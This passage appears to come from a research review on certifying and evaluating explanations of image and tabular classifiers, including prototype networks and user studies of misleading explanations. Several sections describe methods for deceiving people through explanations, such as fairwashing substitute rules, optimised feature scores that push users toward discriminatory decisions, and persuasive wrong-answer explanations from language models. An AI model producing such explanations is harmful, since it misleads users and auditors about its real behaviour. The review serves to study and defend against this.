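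Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that the networks classified confidently. For maps computed at the input pixels on ResNet-18, they could certify almost no pixels of the gradient map, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. LRP did much better, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, did best. LRP's result doesn't contradict the attack that made it display a map of the attacker's choice, because that attack had no fixed size limit and the certificate applies to a smoothed version of LRP.

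A high share of certified pixels is not enough to recommend a method. When Anani and colleagues computed gradient maps at the last layer of ResNet-18, they could certify more pixels than for most other methods, but the maps showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. To detect this, they combined four photographs of different classes into one picture and checked whether the pixels certified as important lay in the right quarter. The gradient maps did no better than chance, while LRP, RISE and a related covering method were almost always right when K was 10.

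The certified perturbations are very small. Assuming brightness values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.10 can change a single colour value of one pixel by about 26 of 256 levels, or every value by a fifteenth of one level. Extending the certificate to 12.2, the length in the truck experiment, would require noise with a standard deviation 18 times the full brightness range, which would obliterate the photograph being explained.

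## What can be proved about prototype explanations

Certifying a saliency map takes many noisy copies of the image, but certifying the simplest kind of prototype model takes little more than a subtraction. This model, a nearest-prototype classifier, stores a few example pictures of each class, measures the distance from a new picture to each example, and predicts the class of the closest one. It has no encoder, so it compares the pixels directly.

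### A certificate from the triangle inequality

Take a picture that the classifier labels correctly. Let d⁺ be its distance to the nearest prototype of the right class and d⁻ its distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. An attacker now changes the picture by a perturbation of length r. By the triangle inequality, this cannot change any of the distances by more than r. The nearest right-class prototype is then at most d⁺ + r away, and every wrong-class prototype is at least d⁻ − r away. The label stays the same as long as d⁺ + r is smaller than d⁻ − r, that is, as long as

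r < (d⁻ − d⁺)/2

In *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) proved this for a wide family of distances. The classifier has to compute d⁺ and d⁻ anyway, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. Another method, based on random noise, needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture, and their program certified the whole test set in that time. The label also stays the same if someone moves every prototype by less than half the gap and leaves the picture alone. This doesn't help against someone who replaces the prototypes outright.

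On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classifier misread 3.7% of the unaltered images. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, the certificate guaranteed that the error could not exceed 20.6%. A PGD attack raised it to 16.4%, fairly close to that maximum. The program can also refuse every input whose certified radius is too small, which catches all successful attacks that stay within the limit on pixel changes. With a limit of 0.3, it would also refuse about 20% of unaltered digits.

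On CIFAR-10, the classifier misclassified 59% of the unaltered images. Distances between pixel values are a poor measure of what a photograph shows, and Saralajew and colleagues expected similar problems on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, showed that half the gap is often a very cautious estimate. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the points equally far from two prototypes w⁺ and w⁻ form a flat boundary. The distance from the picture to this boundary is

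(d⁻ − d⁺)/2 × (d⁻ + d⁺)/‖w⁻ − w⁺‖

The second fraction is always at least 1, because the distances from the picture to the two prototypes add up to at least the distance between the prototypes. On their MNIST model, half the gap averaged 0.39, while the exact radius, which accounts for all the prototypes and the limits of the brightness range, averaged 1.99.

The 2020 certificate guaranteed only 34.4% of the test digits against perturbations of length 1.58. With the exact calculation, Voráček and Hein found the same model safe on 67.1% of them. Their own model was safe on 73.0% and classified 97.3% of unaltered digits correctly.

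### What a deep encoder does to the certificate

Networks such as ProtoPNet measure distances between latent vectors instead of pixels. The triangle inequality still holds, so a latent vector can safely move within a radius of half the gap. But an attacker changes pixels, and ordinary training doesn't limit how far the encoder then moves the vector. If the encoder can stretch distances by up to a factor of 1,000, a latent radius of 0.5 protects only against pixel changes of up to 0.0005. Without a known limit on this stretching, the latent radius doesn't guarantee that any pixel change is safe.

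Voráček and Hein encountered this with photographs. They replaced pixel distance with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by their representations inside a fixed neural network and agrees better with human judgements of similarity. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 80.3%, and they could certify 40.5% of the pictures within a chosen LPIPS distance. But when they attacked the pixels, accuracy fell to 49% if each colour value could change by one level out of 255, and to 0% if it could change by eight. The certificates were still correct, so the attack had evidently moved even the certified pictures further than the certified LPIPS distance, although it changed each value by no more than in the truck experiment.

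Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, state what is missing. Suppose that the label is safe while the latent vector moves by at most ε, and that around this picture the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor L, its local Lipschitz constant. Then the label is safe against every pixel change of length up to

ε/L

The theorem holds because a pixel change of length ε/L moves the latent vector by at most L × ε/L = ε. Khan and colleagues call it "somewhat trivial", and the difficulty is in finding a useful L. A smaller L does not always help. An encoder that maps every picture to the same vector has L = 0, but it can't classify anything. Making every latent vector ten times shorter divides L by ten, but it also divides the gaps between distances by ten, so the guaranteed radius stays the same.

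The researchers tried to keep L small through training. They made a noisy copy of each training picture and penalised the encoder if the distance between the two latent vectors was more than 0.032 times the distance between the pictures. They then froze the encoder and added one prototype per class. The table compares this encoder with an ordinary one. The change needed to alter the label is the average length of the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

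| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary encoder | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy, constrained encoder | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| Change needed to alter the label, ordinary encoder | 1.57 | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| Change needed to alter the label, constrained encoder | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.414 |
| Noisy copies that exceeded the limit | 25% | 95% | 55% |

The constraint clearly helped on MNIST. Under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by 0.20 of the brightness range, the constrained model classified 52.9% of the digits correctly, while every model with an ordinary encoder fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the constraint gave little or no benefit against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Under PGD on Imagenette, a support vector machine attached to the same constrained encoder did better than the prototypes over most of the relevant range.

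Khan and colleagues call this robustness empirical because they never established L. The last row of the table shows how often the encoder broke the limit, but even zeros there wouldn't prove that it never did, because the noisy copies test only random directions. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the violations on Imagenette from 55% to 13%, but accuracy fell to 31%. The attacks may also have been too weak. Each used a single random starting point, and Khan and colleagues recommend repeating the tests with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks that has lowered the reported robustness of nearly every defence it was tried on.

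Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, had already found a way to know L in advance. Their classifier scales each latent vector to length 1, averages the vectors of many noisy copies of the picture, and predicts the class whose prototype is closest to the average. They proved that a perturbation can move this average by at most

√(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.8/σ

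times its own length, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This holds for any encoder, however deep. A program has to estimate the average from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty.

The guaranteed radius is small unless the noise is strong. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so even an averaged vector that coincides with its prototype is at most 1 away from the boundary with another class. Dividing this distance by 0.8/σ gives a radius of at most about 1.25σ. Certifying against a perturbation of length 12.2, the limit in the truck experiment, would require noise with a standard deviation almost ten times the brightness range.

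More recent work on prototype networks still tends to prove guarantees for models without deep encoders. For example, *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) proves the robustness of a shallow network and reports the accuracy of a deep one.

### When the label is safe and the explanation is not

All of these certificates protect the label. Zhang and colleagues extended their method to PixPNet, a prototype network, but the method doesn't use the network's prototypes. They add noise to the numbers a program uses to draw a picture, record how often the network gives each label, and calculate how far the numbers can move before the most common label could change.

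*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) treats the stability of the explanation as a separate criterion, which requires that a slightly perturbed picture get the same explanation if it gets the same label. In Khan and colleagues' models, each class has only one prototype, so the nearest prototype can't change unless the label does. Most prototype networks have several prototypes per class, so the explanation can be much easier to change than the label.

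To illustrate the difference, suppose a nearest-prototype classifier explains each prediction by showing the closest prototype. A picture's latent vector is 2 away from one prototype of the right class, 2.1 from another, and 3 from the nearest prototype of a wrong class.

| | Gap between the distances | Safe movement in latent space | Safe pixel change if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
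| Displayed prototype | 2.1 − 2 = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

A pixel change of length 0.02 can't alter the label, but it might replace the displayed prototype with the other one. This isn't certain, because half the gap is a cautious estimate of the change needed. The swap would be harmless if both prototypes showed the head of the same species, but not if one showed a head and the other a branch.

A stronger constraint on the encoder doesn't remove this difference. Changing L scales both radii by the same factor, so in this example the label's guaranteed radius is always ten times the explanation's. To protect the explanation as well, training would have to widen the gap between the prototypes that the user sees and those that just miss being displayed.

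The same reasoning applies to the ranking in ProtoPNet, which uses the smallest of the 49 distances between a prototype and the patches of the picture. If no patch vector moves by more than r, this smallest distance can't change by more than r, so two prototypes keep their order as long as r is less than half the gap between their distances. Similarly, a prototype's best match can't move to another place in the picture if r is less than half the gap between the distances at the two places. This would rule out moving a head prototype's match from the bird's head to its stomach. Both guarantees require a known L, which an ordinary ProtoPNet doesn't have. They also don't cover ProtoPNet's label, which depends on a weighted sum of all the scores.

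Certificates that protect the explanation itself already exist for gradient maps, and *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) extends them to cover small changes in the model's parameters.

### Two penguins with the same explanation

A prototype explanation can also mislead when nobody has altered the picture, because it may leave out scores that decided the prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary ProtoPNet that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. It divides a photograph into four patches and compares each with five prototypes. The researchers named the prototypes to make the example easier to follow.

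| | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Patch 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Patch 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Highest score | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Weight for emperor penguin | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight for royal penguin | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The model multiplies each prototype's highest score by its weight and adds up the results:

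Emperor: 10×1 + 10×3 + 7×1 = 47

Royal: 5×1 + 10×8 + 15×2 = 115

The model predicts a royal penguin. If the display can show only one prototype, the user learns that patch 4 matched a royal penguin's beak with a score of 8.

In another photograph, the highest scores are 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal beak still scores 8 and ranks first, so the explanation is the same. But the emperor penguin now gets 60 + 70 + 7 = 137 points against an unchanged 115, and the model predicts an emperor penguin. A user who sees only the beak can't tell which penguin the model predicted.

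### Explanations that guarantee the prediction

Soria and colleagues therefore look for explanations that determine the prediction. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input such that every input with the same facts gets the same prediction. Earlier researchers used individual pixel values as the facts, but these mean little to a person, and finding the explanations usually requires slow searches by a general-purpose solver. An abductive latent explanation instead uses the similarity scores between patches and prototypes.

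To check whether a list of scores is sufficient, the program works out the range of values that each unlisted score could still have. For each rival class, it then sets every unlisted score to the value in its range that most favours that rival. If the predicted class still wins in every case, the list guarantees the prediction.

In the penguin example, the displayed score of 8 is the highest, so each of the other four could be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case for the royal penguin, its crest scores 0 and the other three score 8. The emperor penguin then gets 216 points and the royal penguin 120, so the single score does not guarantee the prediction. If the explanation also shows the second-highest score, 3 for the emperor's neck patch, the other three can be at most 3. The worst case is then 81 points for the emperor and 95 for the royal penguin, so the two scores together guarantee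 the prediction. The neck patch score is evidence against the prediction, so an explanation that showed only supporting evidence would leave it out.

This method adds prototypes in order of their scores until the check succeeds. Two other methods list patch-prototype pairs and use geometry to bound the distances for the remaining pairs. One uses the triangle inequality. If a patch is 1 away from prototype A, and A is 5 away from prototype B, then the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from B. The distances between prototypes are fixed in the model, so one reported distance bounds all the others for that patch.

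The other geometric method combines several distances. A patch that is 5 away from each of two prototypes, which are themselves 8 apart, must lie within 3 of their midpoint. If a third prototype is 10 away from that midpoint, its distance to the patch is between 7 and 13. Each further distance can shrink the region where the patch might be. With both geometric methods, the program adds pairs until the check succeeds and then removes every unnecessary pair. None of the three methods needs a solver.

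### How long the guaranteed explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections. For five of these collections, the table shows the average number of prototypes, taken in order of their scores, needed to guarantee a prediction.

| Images | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37 | 62 |
| Cars | 12 | 141 |
| Pets | 68 | 123 |
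| Flowers | 194 | 526 |
| Birds | 217 | 352 |

Only MNIST, with an average of 9, stayed below the ten prototypes that the original ProtoPNet explanation would list. Soria and colleagues conclude from this that nearly all such explanations are misleading for the models they tested. The averages don't quite show that, because a few very long explanations can raise an average. The average for correctly classified cars was 12, but ten prototypes may well have been enough for many of them.

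A list of the strongest evidence can be incomplete without being misleading, as when a doctor names only the two symptoms that mattered most. But Rudin's case for prototype networks is that users see the model's actual computations, and a user who sees 10 of 2,000 scores can't check the result. The display might even look the same for the opposite prediction, as it did with the penguins.

The geometric methods gave shorter explanations for small pictures. On CIFAR-10, explanations based on the triangle inequality needed about 9 patch-prototype pairs on average, compared with 41 prototypes for the simpler method. On birds, they needed 671 pairs for correct predictions and 98,000, which is every possible pair, for wrong ones. Soria and colleagues suggest treating a long explanation as a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

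Some of the length probably comes from the method of proof. The program widens some of the calculated ranges to allow for rounding errors in the software. It also has to rule out every combination of scores within the ranges, including ones that no photograph could produce. A better description of what real photographs look like in latent space might therefore shorten the explanations without changing the network.

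Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extend the approach to networks that measure similarity in other ways. For TesNet, they apply the triangle inequality to the angles between vectors. For networks that describe prototypes as bell-shaped distributions, they convert the scores back into ordinary distances.

PIP-Net doesn't require geometry because its presence values for each patch add up to 1. If one prototype has a value of 0.9, the others can total at most 0.1. Most of its class weights are also zero, so the program can start with the few prototypes that count towards the predicted class, which give that class's exact score. It can then add prototypes until no other class can reach that score.

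The table shows the average number of prototypes in the shortest guaranteed explanations that list whole prototypes. The figure for TesNet on pets was calculated from its 370 prototypes and the reported percentage, 4.4%.

| Network | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| ProtoPNet with bell-shaped prototypes | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| TesNet | 295 | 16 | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 103 | 30 | 18 |

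PIP-Net's result on birds is the most encouraging, since a person could read through 18 prototypes. But the standard deviation was 38, so some explanations must have been far longer. The geometric methods scaled badly. On the bird photographs, they exceeded the time limit for TesNet and for the bell-shaped prototypes, and combining several distances took an average of 41 minutes per photograph for ProtoPNet.

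### What the proofs leave open about human meaning

A guaranteed explanation can still be absurd. If an attacker alters a photograph so that the prototype of a bird's head matches the stomach, the program could still produce an abductive latent explanation that includes this match, and the proof would be valid. The proof guarantees that the scores in the explanation lead to the label, but not that they make sense or would stay the same after a small change to the picture.

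The proofs for deep networks would also hold if someone swapped the displayed pictures but left the latent vectors unchanged. The names in the penguin example don't affect the result either, and Soria and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't link prototypes to human concepts.

Hoffmann and colleagues asked for similarity scores to agree with visible likeness. A small L provides part of this agreement, because it guarantees that two pictures with nearly the same pixels have nearly the same latent vectors. But two patches with nearly the same vector may still look different. For example, an encoder that maps every picture to the same vector satisfies any limit on L, but it gives a beak and a car door the maximum similarity score.

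Requiring that the encoder also never shrink distances too much could guarantee the reverse, but a useful encoder has to shrink some distances. Two photographs of the same beak, one shifted slightly to the left, can differ in thousands of pixels, and the network should still match them, so pixel distance is the wrong measure of what looks alike. LPIPS is a better measure for ordinary pictures, but Voráček and Hein's attack shows that it can also assign a large distance to two pictures when hardly any of their pixels differ much.

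Khan and colleagues compare their results with what they expect a person would see, though they didn't test this with viewers. On MNIST, their best model mostly failed only when the attack had altered the digits so much that people might not recognise them either. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a person would probably still have given the original label at the largest attack budget they tested, so they consider the models not yet robust enough to be interpretable in this sense.

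Huang and colleagues' stability score comes closer to human meaning because it relies on body parts that people marked. But it is an average over test photographs, so it guarantees nothing about any particular photograph.

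## Experiments on whether people notice misleading explanations

A manipulated explanation does harm only if somebody believes it. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested whether law students would believe misleading explanations of a model for bail decisions, which predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime before trial. First, 47 students marked which of 37 features of defendants such a model should use and which it should leave out. They most wanted to leave out race and gender and to include previous jail terms and missed court dates.

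The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. Its if-then rules used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. They also produced three explanations, each a different set of rules that imitated the model's predictions. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

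| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | shown | absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both pairs of features | shown | shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither pair | absent | absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted pair | absent | shown | 98.2% | 88% |

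Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% amounts to one or two people, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The students' reasons also suggest that most of them decided based on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

The students had no way of noticing the deception, because the most trusted explanation predicts the model's output correctly 98.2% of the time. It can do this because other features carry much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani warned every student beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The study had no unwarned group for comparison, so it can't show whether the warning helped, but most students whose explanation didn't mention race still trusted the model.

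The six remaining students used an interactive tool that could answer questions such as how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people is a very small sample, and a dishonest supplier would probably provide the tool as well.

### False labels and invented scores

The predictions in *How do I fool you?* were genuine, but in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) falsified some of the predictions and used explanations to support them. Their classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and Grad-CAM highlighted the words that influenced the label. Participants sometimes saw the model's real label and sometimes saw the opposite label, with the words that Grad-CAM highlights for that opposite label.

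After excluding people who rushed or always gave the same answer, the researchers had 140 participants, who each rated 25 labels. Their average agreement that a label was correct, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.74 for the real labels and 3.58 for the false ones. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, given that the classifier was right about 87% of the time and participants could read the review themselves. Carelessness probably played a part. The study had no group without explanations, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the highlighted words from a general tendency to agree.

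Schneider and colleagues conclude that people can collectively detect deceptive explanations, but they only asked whether the label was correct. They also prove that some lies are undetectable without knowledge of the subject. If a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and explains each label accordingly, someone who doesn't know what either animal looks like can't detect the lie. An explanation that leaves out a feature is easier to expose, because if two inputs differ only in that feature and get different decisions, the feature must matter. A law student could have found the bias by submitting the same defendant twice and changing only the race, but that requires access to the model.

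Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, optimised explanations to influence the people reading them. They recorded how 272 participants made decisions with an AI's recommendation and a list of feature scores, and trained a small network to predict those decisions. They then used the network to search for scores that would push a person towards a chosen answer. The search never used the AI model, and the scores needed no connection to it except that they had to add up in favour of its recommendation.

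The chosen answers were discriminatory. In the reoffending task, for example, the scores were meant to make people predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Another 913 participants saw either these scores or ordinary SHAP or LIME scores, with the same AI predictions. Li and Yin compared the groups' error rates, such as how often participants wrongly expected black and white defendants to reoffend. The manipulated scores made decisions significantly less fair on one of two measures in three of the four tasks (predicting income, predicting reoffending and spotting biased text). The effect was marginal in the fourth task, spotting toxic text.

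Participants rated the manipulated scores about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin infer that people generally fail to detect anything wrong. That is plausible, but nobody asked the participants whether they suspected manipulation, and the similar ratings could also mean that they doubted the ordinary SHAP and LIME scores as much as the manipulated ones.

The same technique could also help people. When Li and Yin chose the target answers to be as accurate as possible, the invented scores led to better decisions than SHAP or LIME in three of the four tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive texts and found that even highlighting random words reliably improved people's decisions. An explanation can therefore improve decisions without being faithful to the model, so a supplier can't cite better decisions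 as proof of faithfulness.

### Persuasive explanations from language models

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions each, with an answer and an explanation written by a language model. Ten answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong, with explanations that used devices such as citations, statistics or flattery to support them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what that trust was based on.

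| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |

The researchers emphasise the first row, which covers about 65% of the answers. But people who rely on an explanation are often those who don't know the answer, so they would have struggled to tell right from wrong anyway. Across all questions, people trusted wrong answers about 0.4 points less. The medical result is more worrying because people trusted the wrong answers more.

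The study didn't compare persuasive explanations of wrong answers with plain explanations of the same answers, so it can't show how much the persuasion added. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) has a more useful control. Its 1,192 participants rated news headlines before and after an AI called them true or false. Some saw only a deceptive verdict, and others also saw a deceptive explanation. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones.

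Fan and colleagues count a trust score of 1 to 3 as "detecting" an attack. But participants may give a low score only because they think the answer is wrong, so the share of low scores does not measure how often people detect manipulated explanations.

### Ordinary explanations and confirmation bias

People also believe wrong predictions when the explanations are honest. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies, each with 50 crowd workers, that tested Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. The researchers mostly hid the class names to stop people from using their own knowledge.

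In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These are the results for photographs of birds:

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right class picked out of four, when the model was right |
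|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that supports what one already believes or has just been told. Someone who sees a prediction next to a heat map may look for reasons the highlighted spot fits, and can nearly always find one if the spot is a bird's head or wing. Showing four explanations at once reduces this bias, because each class has its own supporting evidence.

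Confirmation bias could explain these numbers, but participants may also have assumed that an AI is usually right. A group without explanations could have tested this, but because the class names were hidden, that group would have had nothing to judge. The 53.6% for ProtoPNet is also within the range expected by chance.

The four-way task shows more clearly that Grad-CAM heat maps helped participants work out what the model had predicted but gave them almost no help in judging whether it was right. When the model was wrong, participants found the true class only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They identified the class the model had predicted 53.6% of the time.

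Participants also overestimated how well they understood the methods. Their average self-rating fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 when they learned their scores. They still valued explanations, and on average would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's own scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, they report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, neither significant, and conclude that the model and people disagree. The ProtoPNet result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reported significance levels are consistent with a calculation on only ten data points, probably one for each displayed prototype, and with so few points even a moderate correlation can fail the test. If the best match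 has rank 1, the negative correlations may even point towards agreement between the model and people.

### Following the scores and seeing the likeness

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticise HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, for hiding the similarity scores and for using ProtoPNet's misleading rectangles. In their own study, they outlined the strongest part of the heat map and asked simpler questions. Crowd workers judged whether a prototype showed a recognisable part of the subject, whether it looked like the patch it matched, and which class the model would predict. The photographs showed birds, cars, and domestic and wild members of the cat and dog families.

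| Model | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged alike | Model's decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |

The results in the last column are much more favourable than HIVE's, but the task was easier. Participants saw the ten strongest prototypes, each with a relative score and its class number, so they could often find the answer from the most common class number without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision, which was true of just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. Participants had to predict the model's decision, whereas HIVE tested whether they could tell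 if it was correct.

People can follow a prototype network's arithmetic when the display is simple enough, but most matches don't look alike to them. Davoodi and colleagues noticed that a TesNet with only seven prototypes, one for each class, could reach about 88% accuracy although its matches looked very dissimilar. This result, like the car prototypes in a bird classifier, shows that a network's accuracy is no evidence that its matches look alike.

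Manipulation is also harder to notice because about 60% of ProtoPNet's matches don't look alike even without an attack. An attacker who matches a bird's head with its stomach creates an absurd pair, but a user who treated every odd match as a sign of tampering would raise far too many false alarms.

### Clinicians

Crowd workers have little at stake and little expertise, so results from studying them may not carry over to doctors. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The clinicians first worked alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with both the estimates and prototype explanations that had not been manipulated.

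The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates. Adding explanations lowered it to 14.3 days, but that drop could easily be due to chance. The model alone was off by 9.4 days. Explanations slightly raised the clinicians' confidence but not their stated trust in the model.

Individual clinicians varied widely around these averages. When the explanations appeared, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, though with only ten participants, the study could have missed such a pattern. Because the explanations always came last, practice may account for some of the changes. Still, a manipulated explanation might sway a few clinicians strongly while hardly changing the average.

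The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding SmoothGrad maps raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describes a more positive result from one experiment, in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also cites studies in which people relied too much on AI, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

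### How to measure whether people notice

None of the four studies of misleading explanations with detailed results (Lakkaraju and Bastani, Schneider and colleagues, Li and Yin, and Fan and colleagues) asked participants to identify the manipulated explanations. Measuring detection would require mixing honest and manipulated explanations and reporting how often people flag each kind. Flagging 60% of the manipulated explanations does not show detection if people also flag 60% of the honest ones. Lai and colleagues' test of tampered concept lists came close to this design but had only three participants.

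These studies also don't show whether a warning or training would help. Li and Yin recommend educating users, and Fan and colleagues suggest marking citations that software can't verify, but neither group tested its proposal. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tried to influence radiologists' attitudes before they read mammograms with correct and incorrect AI suggestions. Influencing attitudes is related to warning people, but the deception in that study was not in the explanations. A test of warnings would also need to include honest explanations, since a warning might just make people suspicious of all explanations.

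Noppel and colleagues suggest comparing several explanation methods, but this would help only if users took disagreement between the methods as a warning sign. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* studied how Australian critical-care clinicians react when different methods explain the same prediction differently. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often disagreement would make clinicians suspect manipulation.

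Training people seems most promising for manipulations that leave a visible sign, such as a head matched with a stomach. It could do little to help the law students, because a list of rules that leaves out race looks the same whether or not the model uses race.

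## Audits and deployed systems that rely on explanations

A bank that uses a model to decide on loans and explains its refusals has an incentive to give explanations that nobody can challenge, because a rejected applicant could use an honest one to prove discrimination in court. An employer that screens job applications has the same incentive, and so does a supplier that sells the model together with the explanation software. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) mentions other motives, such as protecting a business secret or stopping applicants from gaming the system.

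Such a company can leave its unfair model unchanged and explain a different one, without retraining the model or searching for perturbations.

### Explaining a fairer model than the real one

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a group of people who sue over a model's decisions and demand an explanation that covers all of them. The company's program, LaundryML, records the model's decision for each member of the group. It then searches for a short list of if-then rules that minimises

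(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the model give different answers. Unfairness is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in the share who get a particular decision. The constants β and λ set the weights of fairness and brevity. The program produces 50 lists for each setting, so the company can pick the most convenient one.

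The researchers tried this on American census records, where the model predicts who earns more than $50,000, and on ProPublica's records of defendants in Florida. They considered only lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, and chose the one that agreed with the model most often.

| Data | Unfairness of the real model | Unfairness of the substitute | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
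| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by their influence put gender second for the real income model and last for the substitute.

The substitute for the reoffending model isn't very convincing, because it contradicts the real decision for one defendant in four, and those defendants could discover this by applying the rules to themselves. The agreement of 90.8% is also less impressive than it sounds, because if a model rejects 80% of applicants, a rule that rejects everyone agrees with it 80% of the time and has no unfairness by this measure.

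The company's task is easier when people complain one at a time. LaundryML can produce separate rules for each person, which only have to match the decision about that person and look fair among similar people. The researchers tested this on 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and found matching rules with an unfairness of zero for every one of them.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the group attack with more datasets, models and measures of fairness. Substitutes with less than half the real model's unfairness agreed with it on more than 92% of income records, 96% of a bank's marketing records, 90% of credit card records and 81% of COMPAS records. The credit card result is weak evidence because the real models had little unfairness to hide (at most 0.04). Agreement was lowest on COMPAS, where the gap between black and white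 defendants was 0.24 to 0.28.

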